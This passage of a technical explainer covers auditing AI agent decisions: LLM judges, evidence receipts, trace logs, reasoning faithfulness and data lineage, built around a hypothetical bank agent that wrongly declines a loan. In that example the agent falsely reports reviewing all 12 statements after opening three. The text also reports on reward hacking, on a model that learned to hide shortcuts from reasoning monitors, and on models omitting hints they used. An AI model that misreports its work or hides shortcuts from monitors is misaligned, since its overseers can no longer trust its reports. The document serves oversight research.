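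Model judges can also favor closeness to the source over explanation. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a judge gave top marks to some interpretations that closely repeated the source text but explained little, and marked down inferences that people considered sound. Such a judge might prefer a summary that lists the bank agent's eight actions to one warning that a seven-month-old record may be out of date.

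More information does not always help a model tell an agent's false reports of success from true ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models on this, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For one judge, adding the full task specification changed the score from 0.640 to 0.632. The judges tended to treat long sequences of calls as a sign that the agent had finished, whether or not any call had changed anything.

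Mohammadi (2026) found in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated customer-support desk, that instructions to check each step can make a large difference. Mohammadi copied correct runs and planted one fault in each copy, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

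When the same model received every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it was poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The model caught one of the four promises every time it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. A judge like this might find that the bank agent had skipped nine statements and still miss its claim to have reviewed all 12.

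Approving weak explanations can do harm. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) had models explain software bugs and then repair them. Explanations with low quality scores sometimes led to fewer successful repairs than having no explanation.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A more direct way to control a summary is to require evidence for each of its claims. *ProCARE* (2026), a system that automates data studies, admits a factual claim to its report only if the claim passes two tests:

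admit = 1 if trace = 1 and policy = 1, otherwise 0

The trace test requires a certificate linking the claim to support such as a validated result and the code that produced it. The policy test checks whether that support justifies the wording. A descriptive analysis, for example, cannot support a claim about causes. If a claim fails a test, the system removes it or rewrites it as a limitation. For the bank, "We reviewed all 12 of your statements" would become "The agent opened three of your 12 statements." *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) leaves the correction to a person. Its ledger records each claim, its evidence and the relation between them, then flags what the author should review.

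These links are useful only if the agent cannot invent the evidence. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a system in which the software that runs a tool call also creates a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, coded fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results and some extracted facts. The software signs it with a secret key that the language model never receives, so the model cannot forge a receipt for a call that did not happen. The model tags each claim in its answer as, for example, a direct result, an inference or a statement that a search found nothing, and the software checks the claim against the receipts.

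Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It detected 91% of the errors and raised false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 82.3% of inferences presented as facts. Detecting such inferences depends partly on the model tagging its own claims accurately.

In the bank's case, the receipt for step 3 correctly records 12 results, because the agent listed 12 statements. A program that compared only numbers could therefore accept the claim that the agent reviewed 12 statements. To reject that claim, the program has to distinguish listing a file from reading it.

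*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that grades agents' work against a list of criteria. One model searches the trace and the final state of the environment, and proposes claims with the location of the evidence for each. A separate verifier retrieves the evidence. It compares exact values mechanically and sends interpretive claims to a model that receives only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and lists those claims in a receipt.

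In a test with 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, Sauron detected 97% of the planted faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs. The best competing judge with access to the full trace detected 84% and wrongly flagged 13%. Sauron did much worse on real errors in the TRAIL traces. With the strongest model tested, it identified both the location and type of 44% of the annotated errors in the question-answering traces and 10% of those in the coding traces.

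Sauron's good results depend more on access to the trace than on the separate verification of claims. The full system scored 0.96 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms. Removing access to the trace lowered the score by 0.15. Removing claim verification lowered it by 0.03, and all of that drop came from interpretive claims. A bank with a limited budget should therefore make sure its summariser can search the complete trace before paying for a second model to check each claim, although the second check might matter more for a false sentence like the one about the 12 statements.

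Claims can also depend on a chain of earlier work. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns a coding agent's session into a graph, where links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports" connect claims to actions and files. In one of the paper's two examples, an agent added a function to a software library, tested it, then added a safeguard for missing input and tested again. The agent reported one passing test run in its final status, but the graph showed which behaviour each run had covered.

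In this system, fixed rules extract the underlying records, but a language model groups them and draws the links, and it can make mistakes in both. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records visible beside the graph. Two examples are not enough to show that the graph helps reviewers find more errors or find them faster. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes a suitable measure, the number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim when given its sources and the graph.

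One receipt for a whole summary may be too coarse. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) studied an agent that built a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and gave an account of what its work depended on. When the study deleted material to test these accounts, receipts that covered a whole summary were wrong about two thirds of the time, nearly always because they implied that the work was still valid. Receipts for individual sentences were far more faithful. In the bank's message, a single receipt could cover both the accurate 45% calculation and the false claim about the statements, whereas separate receipts would make it easier to see that the second claim lacked support.

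### Good evidence for a wrong conclusion

A summary can pass all these checks and still mislead the customer. Every link from the 45% figure back to the credit bureau's record is genuine, but the record is out of date.

Basu acknowledges that a valid receipt can contain wrong data. In the artificial scenarios, 98.7% of the claims that the system marked as fully verified were correct, and most of the remaining errors came from the tools. But the planted errors were in the agents' answers, not in the tools' results, so the figure is weak evidence of how reliable the system would be at a bank that relies on old records. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), no benchmark in its catalogue evaluates the complete chain from original source to final answer.

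The wording of a requirement can affect whether a record passes the check. The bureau's seven-month-old record appears to be enough if the bank asks the program to check that the agent found "the customer's debts", but a careful check should reject it if the bank asks for "the customer's debts as of today".

*EA-Graph* (2026), a system for coding agents, records evidence and freshness separately, so a fact can be both proven and stale. If any fact behind an answer is stale, the system withholds the answer and identifies what needs updating. This is close to what the bank needs, but the system calls a fact stale when its source has changed since the agent read it. Here the customer's debts have changed but the bureau's record has not, so the bank would also need a rule such as a maximum age for credit records.

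Relying on the model alone to detect the problem would be risky. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated documents can lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly without them. The bank's agent has even less protection, because it has no prior information about the customer's debts to compare with the record.

A log-based summary can still include a warning to the customer about the age of the bureau's record and the nine unopened statements, but, like the agent's own report, it cannot mention the repayment. If the customer later proves the repayment, the bank will need to correct the explanation without erasing what the agent relied on. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) allows such corrections by storing the claim, its evidence and the result of checking it as separate items. The bank could then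 mark the claim about the loan as invalid and keep the bureau's record as evidence of how the mistake happened.

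## Intermediate steps: logged actions and written reasoning

A bank that does not want to depend on a summary can read the trace itself. Readers can usually tell from the log what the agent did, but seldom why. The model's own written account of its reasoning appears to explain why, so it matters a good deal how far readers can trust that account.

### The fields of a log

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out a common format for such logs. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats let monitoring tools from different companies read the same records. The basic record is the span, which describes one timed operation. A step of the bank agent's run normally produces two spans, one for the model call that chooses an action and one for the tool call that carries it out. A shared trace identifier links them.

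If the bank's software follows these conventions, the call to the credit bureau (step 5) might leave the record below. The field names beginning with "gen_ai" are OpenTelemetry's, and the values are invented.

| Span | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Start time | 2 December 2026, 10:14:02 |
| Model call | `gen_ai.request.model` | bank-model |
| Model call | `gen_ai.response.model` | bank-model-2026-10-14 |
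| Model call | `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens` | 212 |
| Tool call | Start time | 2 December 2026, 10:14:07 |
| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name` | credit_bureau_lookup |
| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Customer number; full record |
| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Record of 2 May 2026: debt payments of $1,395 a month, including a $310 loan |

The record has two model names because a vendor can put a new version behind an old name. In one of OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, the software requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". The bank needs the more specific name to replay the run with the same model. It also helps to know the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, and the seed, which makes a repeated request more likely to give the same result. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the full list of fields, has a separate entry for the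 agent's version because a bank can change an agent's instructions or tools without changing the model.

The reasoning field in the table gives only a count of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Code from OpenTelemetry stores the reasoning text separately, as its own message type, so that readers can tell it apart from the model's ordinary output and from tool results. If the vendor withholds the text, the log may show that the model used 212 tokens for reasoning before it called the bureau, but not what the reasoning was.

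The field names are not final. OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026. According to Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, that repository still had no official release on 21 August, and the conventions were still marked "Development". A bank that keeps logs for years should therefore record which version of the conventions each log follows.

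### What a log omits by default

A log in this format can leave out nearly everything that matters in the bank's case. OpenTelemetry advises software not to record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and likely to contain personal data. The arguments and results of tool calls are also recorded only if the user opts in. With the default settings, the record of step 5 would show that the agent called the credit bureau and that the call succeeded, but not the $310 loan or the date of the bureau's record.

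The default record would show even less about step 4, where the agent opened three statements with one call. It would show that the tool call succeeded, but not how many statements it opened, so the bank could not use the log to refute the agent's claim to have reviewed all 12. Opting in after a complaint arrives does not help, because the software has already discarded the contents.

OpenTelemetry describes two ways to store message contents. A developer can write them directly into the spans, which suits small volumes and testing, or store them elsewhere and put only a reference in each span. It recommends the second for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, since the operator can then let engineers see the timings without giving them access to customers' bank statements. Either way, the software may shorten long messages in the stored copy, so the model may still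 have received the full text of a bank statement that is shortened in the log.

The most useful optional field is the input to each model call. It holds the messages sent to the model, in order, which make up most of the context at that step. Without it, a reader has to reconstruct the context from earlier steps, which fails once the software has replaced old text with a shorter version, as Codex does in long runs.

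### The refusal in the log

If the bank did opt in, five of the eight steps contain most of what a reader needs.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | list_statements | Last 12 months | 12 files, December 2025 to November 2026 |
| 4 | open_statements | September, October and November 2026 | Contents of three files |
| 5 | credit_bureau_lookup | Customer number; full record | Record of 2 May 2026: $1,395 a month, including a $310 loan |
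| 7 | calculate | 1,395 / 3,100 | 0.45 |
| 8 | send_decision | Decline; message mentions a review of all 12 statements | Sent |

These rows alone show the old bureau record, the nine unopened statements and the false claim in step 8. The July 2026 statement, which shows that the loan was repaid, is in the list but was not opened.

The table does not show why the agent skipped the other nine statements. A log contains an agent's actions but not the options it rejected, and several explanations fit the same five rows. The bank's instructions may have specified "recent statements". The tool may have accepted only three files per call. The model may have judged that three months were enough to estimate income, or it may have assumed that the bureau's record covered the debts. The bank can check the first two possibilities if it kept the instructions and the tool definitions, which are both optional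 fields. The other two concern the model's reasons, for which the log has no field.

### Trace-based checks compared with feature attribution

A reader can learn something about why agents fail by checking many traces for the same faults, even without knowing the agents' reasons. Chaduvula and colleagues compared this approach with feature attribution.

The researchers first tested attribution on a task that suits it, using two small classifiers that sorted job advertisements into IT jobs and others. They measured how similar the ranking of influential words stayed after small changes to the input. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical ranking, was 0.86 for the simpler classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network. Attribution can therefore be fairly stable for a single prediction, depending on the model.

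Next, the researchers collected traces from two agent tests. They ran OpenAI's o4-mini on TAU-bench Airline, which has 50 customer-service tasks, such as changing or cancelling a booking. They ran GPT-4.1 on AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks that involve finding information on the web. GPT-5 then read every trace through Docent, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and decided whether the agent had violated each of six requirements. The airline results were as follows.

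| Requirement | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep consistent track of the state | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Act in line with the user's goal | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Follow a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Notice errors and recover from them | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Choose suitable tools | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Call tools correctly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

The clearest difference is in state tracking, which means keeping an accurate picture of the task as it changes. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs where the judge found a state-tracking error and in 73.5% of the others. The researchers describe a slow failure in which the agent works from an outdated constraint or confuses one item with another. Each early step looks reasonable, but the mistakes accumulate until the agent can no longer recover.

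The bank agent did something similar when it treated a repaid loan as current, although a judge that reads only the trace could not detect the repayment.

Some violations are weak evidence of failure. Agents made incorrect tool calls more often in successful runs than in failed ones, and the researchers suggest that these were mostly minor errors from which the agents recovered. A bank that treated every flagged step as the cause of a bad decision would often be wrong.

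To include attribution in the comparison, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one for each requirement. They trained a simple statistical model to predict success from those values, then used SHAP, a common attribution method, to measure how much each value influenced the predictions. The user's goal had the most influence (0.47), followed by state tracking and correct tool calls (both 0.42), while the other three scored between 0.09 and 0.12. They conclude that attribution can rank types of fault across many runs but cannot locate the fault in a single run.

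That conclusion is probably right, but this experiment only weakly supports it. Six yes-or-no values contain no information about the order of the steps, so no method could have used them to find the step where a run went wrong. The researchers did not try attribution on the agents' models at individual steps, which would have been a fairer comparison. The six values also came from the trace-based checks, so the attribution method depended on data from the method it was being compared with.

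There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The airline percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the paper's table of runs lists 22 failures and 28 successes, without explaining the difference. Even with the counts that the percentages imply, a gap in state-tracking errors at least this wide would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the study made 12 such comparisons across the two tests. On AssistantBench, the judge found unsuitable tool choices in 48.4% of failures and in no successes, but only two runs succeeded. The study reports no human check of the judge's verdicts. The results are also correlations, since a hard task could cause an agent both to lose track of the state and to fail. They are a reason to look for state-tracking errors in a failed run, but not evidence that such errors caused half the failures.

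### From reasoning to conclusion, and from conclusion to action

Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each intention an agent states to the action and result that followed, and pointing out any mismatch. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, took this idea further by testing separately whether the agent's stated conclusion follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches that conclusion.

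Wang ran the tests on language models playing Texas Hold'em poker, because a computer can work out a reasonable action for each decision. Two numbers matter. Equity is the player's estimated chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the share of the final pot that the player must pay to stay in:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

For example, calling 10 chips into a pot of 50 gives pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. Under Wang's rule, a model should fold when its equity is below the pot odds, raise when its equity is more than 0.05 above them, and call in between.

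The model's action nearly always matched the conclusion of its reasoning when Wang measured the conclusion properly. At first, a program searched the model's free text for the last phrase such as "should raise" or "best to call", and about a quarter of the actions appeared to contradict the reasoning. These contradictions almost disappeared when the models had to state their decision on a separate line in a fixed format.

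| Model | Contradictions, phrase search | Contradictions, explicit decision line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few cases to measure | 1.4% |

The high rates were an artefact of the search. Players who think aloud mention options they then reject, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and the program often picked the wrong option. It also found no conclusion in 49% of Haiku's responses. The reliability of a claim that an agent often acts against its own reasoning therefore depends partly on how the researchers extracted the conclusion from that reasoning.

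The low rates also make the models look more consistent than they should, because the decision line came just before the action in the same response and the model only had to repeat a word it had just written. An agent that carries out an announced plan over dozens of steps has many more chances to depart from it. The coding agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps.

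The models did worse at drawing the right conclusion from their reasoning. In a separate test, Haiku had to write out its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Of 1,928 complete responses, 62.1% matched the reference action. Wang could interpret 653 of the 731 errors:

- In 37.8%, the equity estimate was off by more than 0.15.
- In 33.4%, the inputs were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision did not follow from them.
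- In 28.8%, the numbers were close to a threshold.

In one example of a misapplied rule, Haiku estimated equity at 0.42 and pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise because 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217, but Haiku called on the grounds that the hand had only "marginal strength". All but one of the 218 misapplications erred toward caution, which would be very unlikely if the model were just bad at comparing numbers.

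Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and the share of decisions that matched the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. So the cautious language in the reasoning was a sign of a habit that new instructions could partly correct.

The pattern varies between models. Misapplied rules made up only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's interpretable errors, and inaccurate estimates 51.5%. DeepSeek-Reasoner completed the required format in only 62% of its responses. The format may also change how a model decides. The poker software gives the model all the information it is allowed to see at each decision, whereas an agent has to choose what to look up.

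The bank agent would pass both of Wang's tests. Its reasoning would put payments at 45% of income and the limit at 40%, those figures justify declining, and the agent did decline. The error was in an input, so checking the agent's logic against its own numbers cannot reveal it. The tests would help if the agent refused a different customer "out of caution" when payments were 38% of income. The bank could catch that mistake by comparing the 38% with the 40% limit in the agent's own text.

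### Influences that written reasoning omits

Wang's tests also cannot show that the written reasoning produced the decision, because a model can write a valid argument for an answer it reached another way. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the reasoning produced the decision.

Wang recounts two early examples, both from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to questions and found that the cues swayed models that never mentioned them in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is corrupted, it probably did not rely on that reasoning.

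Models trained to reason at length had the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now well out of date, and the percentages do not apply to current ones.

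These experiments used single questions, so nothing depended on the reasoning after the model answered. *Verify Before You Commit* argues that agents are different because they reuse their reasoning. An unsupported assumption can stay in the agent's context or memory and influence later actions, even if it began as an excuse for a choice already made. In the paper's example, an agent correctly names the book series *Animorphs*, but it assumes that a phrase in the question refers to a particular book in that series when it was supposed to establish this. A test that checked only the answer would miss the mistake.

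The paper measures faithfulness in its own way. It gives each reasoning step a score between 0 and 1 for how well the task, the earlier steps and the available evidence support it, and then computes:

unfaithfulness = steps with a score below a set threshold / all steps

This measure tests only whether the agent's context supports a statement, so a statement that fails it may still have caused the agent's decision. Suppose the bank agent wrote before step 4, "The older statements will show the same debts." Nothing in its context supports that sentence, so the measure would count it as unfaithful, but it may be why the agent stopped at three statements. The bank should keep the sentence as a possible explanation of the run without accepting it as a fact about the customer.

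### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

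According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61% over the course of training, but features of the model's solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

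This could mislead someone who monitors the reasoning. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and left out about 11. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there would be 126 at the end, and the model would have mentioned about 80 and left out about 46. The monitor would see slightly fewer shortcuts, although the real number had grown by about a quarter. These figures are approximate, because a solution can have the features that Google counted without being a shortcut.

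In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this was one small run with one comparison, and no production model came from it. The result does not measure how often Gemini 4 Argon takes shortcuts without mentioning them.

A bank could repeat the mistake on a small scale if it trained its agent on reviewers' ratings and the reviewers marked down reasoning that admitted to skipping statements. The agent might learn to stop admitting it rather than to read more of them. Google concluded that developers should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

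Some models may also be able to adjust their reasoning without such training. In October 2026, Cheng noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher than all current models on CoTControl, a test of how well a model can control its chain of thought. This ability makes the text easier to manipulate, though it is not evidence that a model uses it to hide anything.

### What providers let users read

Most customers of the large AI companies cannot read the raw reasoning. OpenAI has withheld it since its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and offers summaries instead, as in Bolin's Codex example. Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched to summaries written by a separate model with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Google also switched Gemini from raw reasoning to summaries that year.

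AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, has a draft specification for providers that keep the real chain of thought private. The application receives an encrypted block it cannot read, stores it and later sends it back to the provider. Interfaces typically show any readable reasoning in a collapsed panel, but the draft also allows them to hide it.

The encrypted reasoning can influence the agent's later steps, because the provider can decrypt it and give it back to the model. The bank therefore stores part of the agent's context but cannot inspect it. It can read only a summary of the model's own account of its reasoning. If that summary omits the nine unopened statements, the bank cannot tell whether the model never considered them or the summariser left the passage out. The bank also cannot run tests like Lanham and colleagues', which require editing the reasoning itself.

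Some reasoning may never be put into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) quoted a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets a model work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. If it does, even OpenAI would have less of the model's reasoning to read. The report does not establish how much of that reasoning would go unwritten.

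### When unfaithful reasoning is still informative

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model's written reasoning can be informative, especially on hard tasks. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so its reasoning may omit the hint. When a task needs more computation than the model can do without writing, the model has to work through it in text, and that text is likely to show how it reached the answer.

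By this argument, readers should trust written reasoning most when the model needs it to do the task. If the bank agent had to reconcile debts across 12 statements, its reasoning would probably show which debts it counted. A quick choice to open three files instead of 12 needs hardly any reasoning, so the reason given for it deserves less trust, yet this is the choice that the bank cannot explain from the log.

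Written reasoning is also better evidence that a model did something than that it did not. At the end of Google's training run, which discouraged the model from mentioning its shortcuts, it still mentioned 63.6% of them. A monitor reading the text could have caught most of the shortcuts, but finding no mention of one would have been weak evidence that the model had not taken it.

Written reasoning can be useful even when it is flawed. Haiku's remarks about "marginal strength" did not justify its decisions under the rule it had just stated, but they led to a change in the instructions that halved the misapplications. Wang could measure that improvement without knowing whether the remarks described what had happened inside the model.

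The bank can check its agent's reasoning in the same way. Suppose the text before step 4 reads, "Three recent statements are enough to estimate income, and the bureau will cover debts." This fits the log, since the agent opened three statements and then called the bureau. The bank could replay the run from step 3 several times with the original instructions and several times with an added warning that bureau records may be months old. If the agent usually opened all 12 statements after the warning but not without it, the stated reason would be more credible, and the bank would have found a way to prevent another mistaken refusal. If the text did not mention the other nine statements, the bank should not conclude that the agent had overlooked them.

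## Data lineage: tracing a decision back to its inputs

Data lineage links each of the bank agent's steps to the earlier steps it depended on, whereas a trace lists the steps in the order they happened. With lineage, someone can start from the refusal and follow the links backwards without reading the whole run or trusting the agent's explanation.

### Lineage and provenance

Lineage is the part of provenance that links a result to its inputs. The lineage of the 45% traces back to the credit bureau's record, while its provenance would also include which lender reported the $310 loan to the bureau and when.

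Recent texts distinguish provenance from lineage in different ways. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) treats provenance as mainly a matter of where data originated, although the definition it quotes also covers processing. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) uses "provenance" for the whole record of a workflow, including an agent's prompts and decisions, and "lineage" for the path from one decision back to its first input. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses "decision–action lineage" for a record that runs from source data through the decision to the action, its effect and any feedback. A bank that buys a "lineage" product should therefore ask which of these records the product keeps.

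### The W3C PROV model

W3C PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, gives provenance records a common structure with three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data, such as a bank statement. An activity is a process, such as a calculation. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity, so the bank, the customer and the AI system are all agents in PROV.

Tracing relies mainly on two relations: an activity "used" an entity, and an entity "was generated by" an activity. The calculator call at step 7 used the numbers 1,395 and 3,100, and the 45% was generated by that call. To trace any item, a reader finds the activity that generated it, then the entities that activity used, then the activities that generated those, and so on.

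Souza and colleagues extended PROV to cover AI agents. Their software records the following at each call.

| Event | What the software records |
|---|---|
| Tool call | Arguments, results, the agent responsible, the machine that ran the call, and its use of processor and disk |
| Model call | Prompt, response, model name, provider, settings such as temperature and, optionally, response time |

The software also links each tool call to the model calls that informed it, each model call to its prompt and response, and each response to the agent. So far it records only the agent's name and identifier, although the design has room for the versions of its model and tools. An ordinary log could hold much of the same content. The graph adds links, which let a reader ask questions that cross several steps or several runs. Souza and colleagues give five examples:

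- What is the complete lineage of this decision, back to the first input?
- Which options did the agent have, and what reasoning led to its choice?
- What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- How did this decision influence later activities?
- Where did wrong data originate, and how did it spread?

The last question is especially useful to a bank, which could start from an outdated bureau record and find every other decision that used it. The answer about the agent's reasoning is less reliable, because the software can retrieve only what the model wrote.

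Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a metal-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The printer builds a part layer by layer, while a physics model predicts the results of different settings and an agent built on GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice feeds into the next layer. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the researchers ran their queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one. The demonstration shows that the graph can answer the five questions, but the researchers did not measure how often the answers are complete or whether they help engineers find errors faster. The printing workflow also has fixed stages that pass named items to one another, whereas the bank's agent chooses its own next step.

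### The refusal as a graph

In PROV's terms, the main part of the bank's graph looks like this.

| Entity | Activity that generated it | What the activity used |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal | Model call at step 8 | The context, including the 45% and the 40% limit |
| 45% | Calculator call at step 7 | 1,395 and 3,100 |
| Income of $3,100 a month | Model call at step 6 | The context, including three statements |
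| Bureau record: $1,395 a month, including the $310 loan | Bureau lookup at step 5 | The customer's number |
| Contents of three statements | File call at step 4 | The September, October and November statements |
| List of 12 statements | File call at step 3 | The customer's account |

The refusal can be traced back to the 45%, then to the $1,395, and then to the bureau's seven-month-old record. It can't be traced further unless the bureau supplies its own provenance.

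The link between the calculator and the bureau's record is weaker than the table suggests. The software stored 1,395 both in the record and as the model's input to the calculator, but it did not track whether the model copied the number from the record. A match is good evidence of copying for an unusual figure such as 1,395, but poor evidence for a number such as 12, which could come from the list of statements, a loan term or the number of months in a year.

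A search backwards from the refusal cannot find the July statement, which shows the repayment, because nothing in the run used it. The bank can still find the nine unopened statements by searching for files that appear in the list from step 3 but that no activity used. This works only because the agent requested a list and the software kept the result. If the agent had asked for just the latest three statements, the graph would contain no sign that others existed.

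### Why, how and where in databases

Database researchers have more precise terms for what a result depends on. Why-provenance identifies the input rows that together are enough to produce a result. Where-provenance identifies the place a value was copied from. How-provenance describes how the inputs combined, including whether the result needed all of them or could have come from any one.

In the bank's case, the where-provenance of the $310 is the loan's line in the bureau's record. The why-provenance of the refusal consists of the debts, the income and the policy. For how-provenance, researchers often write multiplication for inputs that a result needs together and addition for alternatives. Suppose an old application form also listed the repaid loan, and either source was enough for the agent to count it. With p for the policy, i for the income, b for the bureau's record and f for the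 form, the how-provenance of the refusal is roughly:

p × i × (b + f)

A database can work out such an expression because a query specifies which rows to read and how to combine them. The bank's refusals came from a language model, which has no query to inspect. If ordinary code had made the decisions from a table of debts, the bank could get an expression for them.

### Why complete lineage is not enough

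Ordinary code has exact dependencies. The calculator at step 7 divides one number by another, and nothing else in the bank's systems can change the answer. A model call, however, may depend on anything in its context. When the model wrote the refusal, its context held the bank's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's request, the policy, the list of files, three statements, the bureau's record and the agent's earlier text. The software doesn't record which of these affected the decision, so a complete lineage has to include all of them. It would be accurate, but it would show the $310 loan no more prominently than a grocery payment in October.

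A useful lineage therefore has to separate three claims about an input.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence | Examples from the bank's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was available | The agent could have opened it | A recorded list of files, or the agent's permissions | All 12 statements |
| It was read | Its text reached the model's context | Tool results and the inputs to model calls | Three statements, the policy, the bureau's record |
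| It made a difference | The decision would have changed without it | A deletion test | The $310 loan |

PROV's "used" relation generally establishes only that an input was read. If the graph records that the agent used the October statement, an auditor can't conclude from that relation alone that the statement affected the refusal.

An input can also matter because the agent did not read it. Deletion tests and feature attribution cannot measure the effect of a statement that the agent never opened. To measure that effect, the bank would have to add the July statement to the context and run the decision again.

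### Matching the decision to its likely sources

One way to narrow the set with little computation is to find the input that each sentence of the output most resembles. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng et al., 2026) describes a program that does this alongside a running agent, without calling the agent's model again. The program finds the passage in each input document that is closest in meaning to the sentence, then assigns the sentence to the closest of these passages. It uses the similarity as a confidence score and attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge, so a similarity of 0.7 would leave 0.3 for the model.

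The researchers tested the program on answers to ten questions in Chinese, each with web pages as sources. It identified the right type of source (the user's prompt, a web page or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model wrote the answer. A variant that compared each output sentence with every input sentence was right for only 41% to 57%. A web page can contain thousands of sentences and a prompt only two or three, so the closest match was often on a web page by chance.

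A source can resemble a statement without having caused the model to make it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads a source, the source caused the statement without supporting it. The bank agent's false claim to have reviewed all 12 statements would probably match the list of 12 files from step 3. The program would then show that list as the claim's source, and a hurried reader might take it as confirmation.

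A language model can also search the trace. *TRACE* (2026) starts from the difference between what the user expected and what the agent produced, then has a model read backwards from the final response to the earliest item that conflicts with the user's expectation. The method relies mainly on the agent's written reasoning, where the agent often names its sources with phrases such as "According to the KB" (knowledge base). If the bank's vendor withholds that reasoning, or the reasoning omits the bureau's record, the method loses its main source of evidence.

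### Deleting an input

A deletion test looks for effect directly. Instead of only noting whether the decision changes, the tester can measure how much less likely the model becomes to take the same action without the input:

drop(s) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

Here a is the action, C is the context, s is the source under test, and p is the probability that the model assigns to the action. In an invented example, the model declines with probability 0.98 when the loan is in the context and 0.03 when it is not. The drop in log probability is ln(0.98/0.03), or about 3.5. If removing a $30 debt lowers the probability only from 0.98 to 0.97, the drop in log probability is about 0.01.

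Without the repaid loan, the ratio falls from 45% to 35%, so the agent should approve the request. But the bank will get this result only if it deletes the right thing at the right step:

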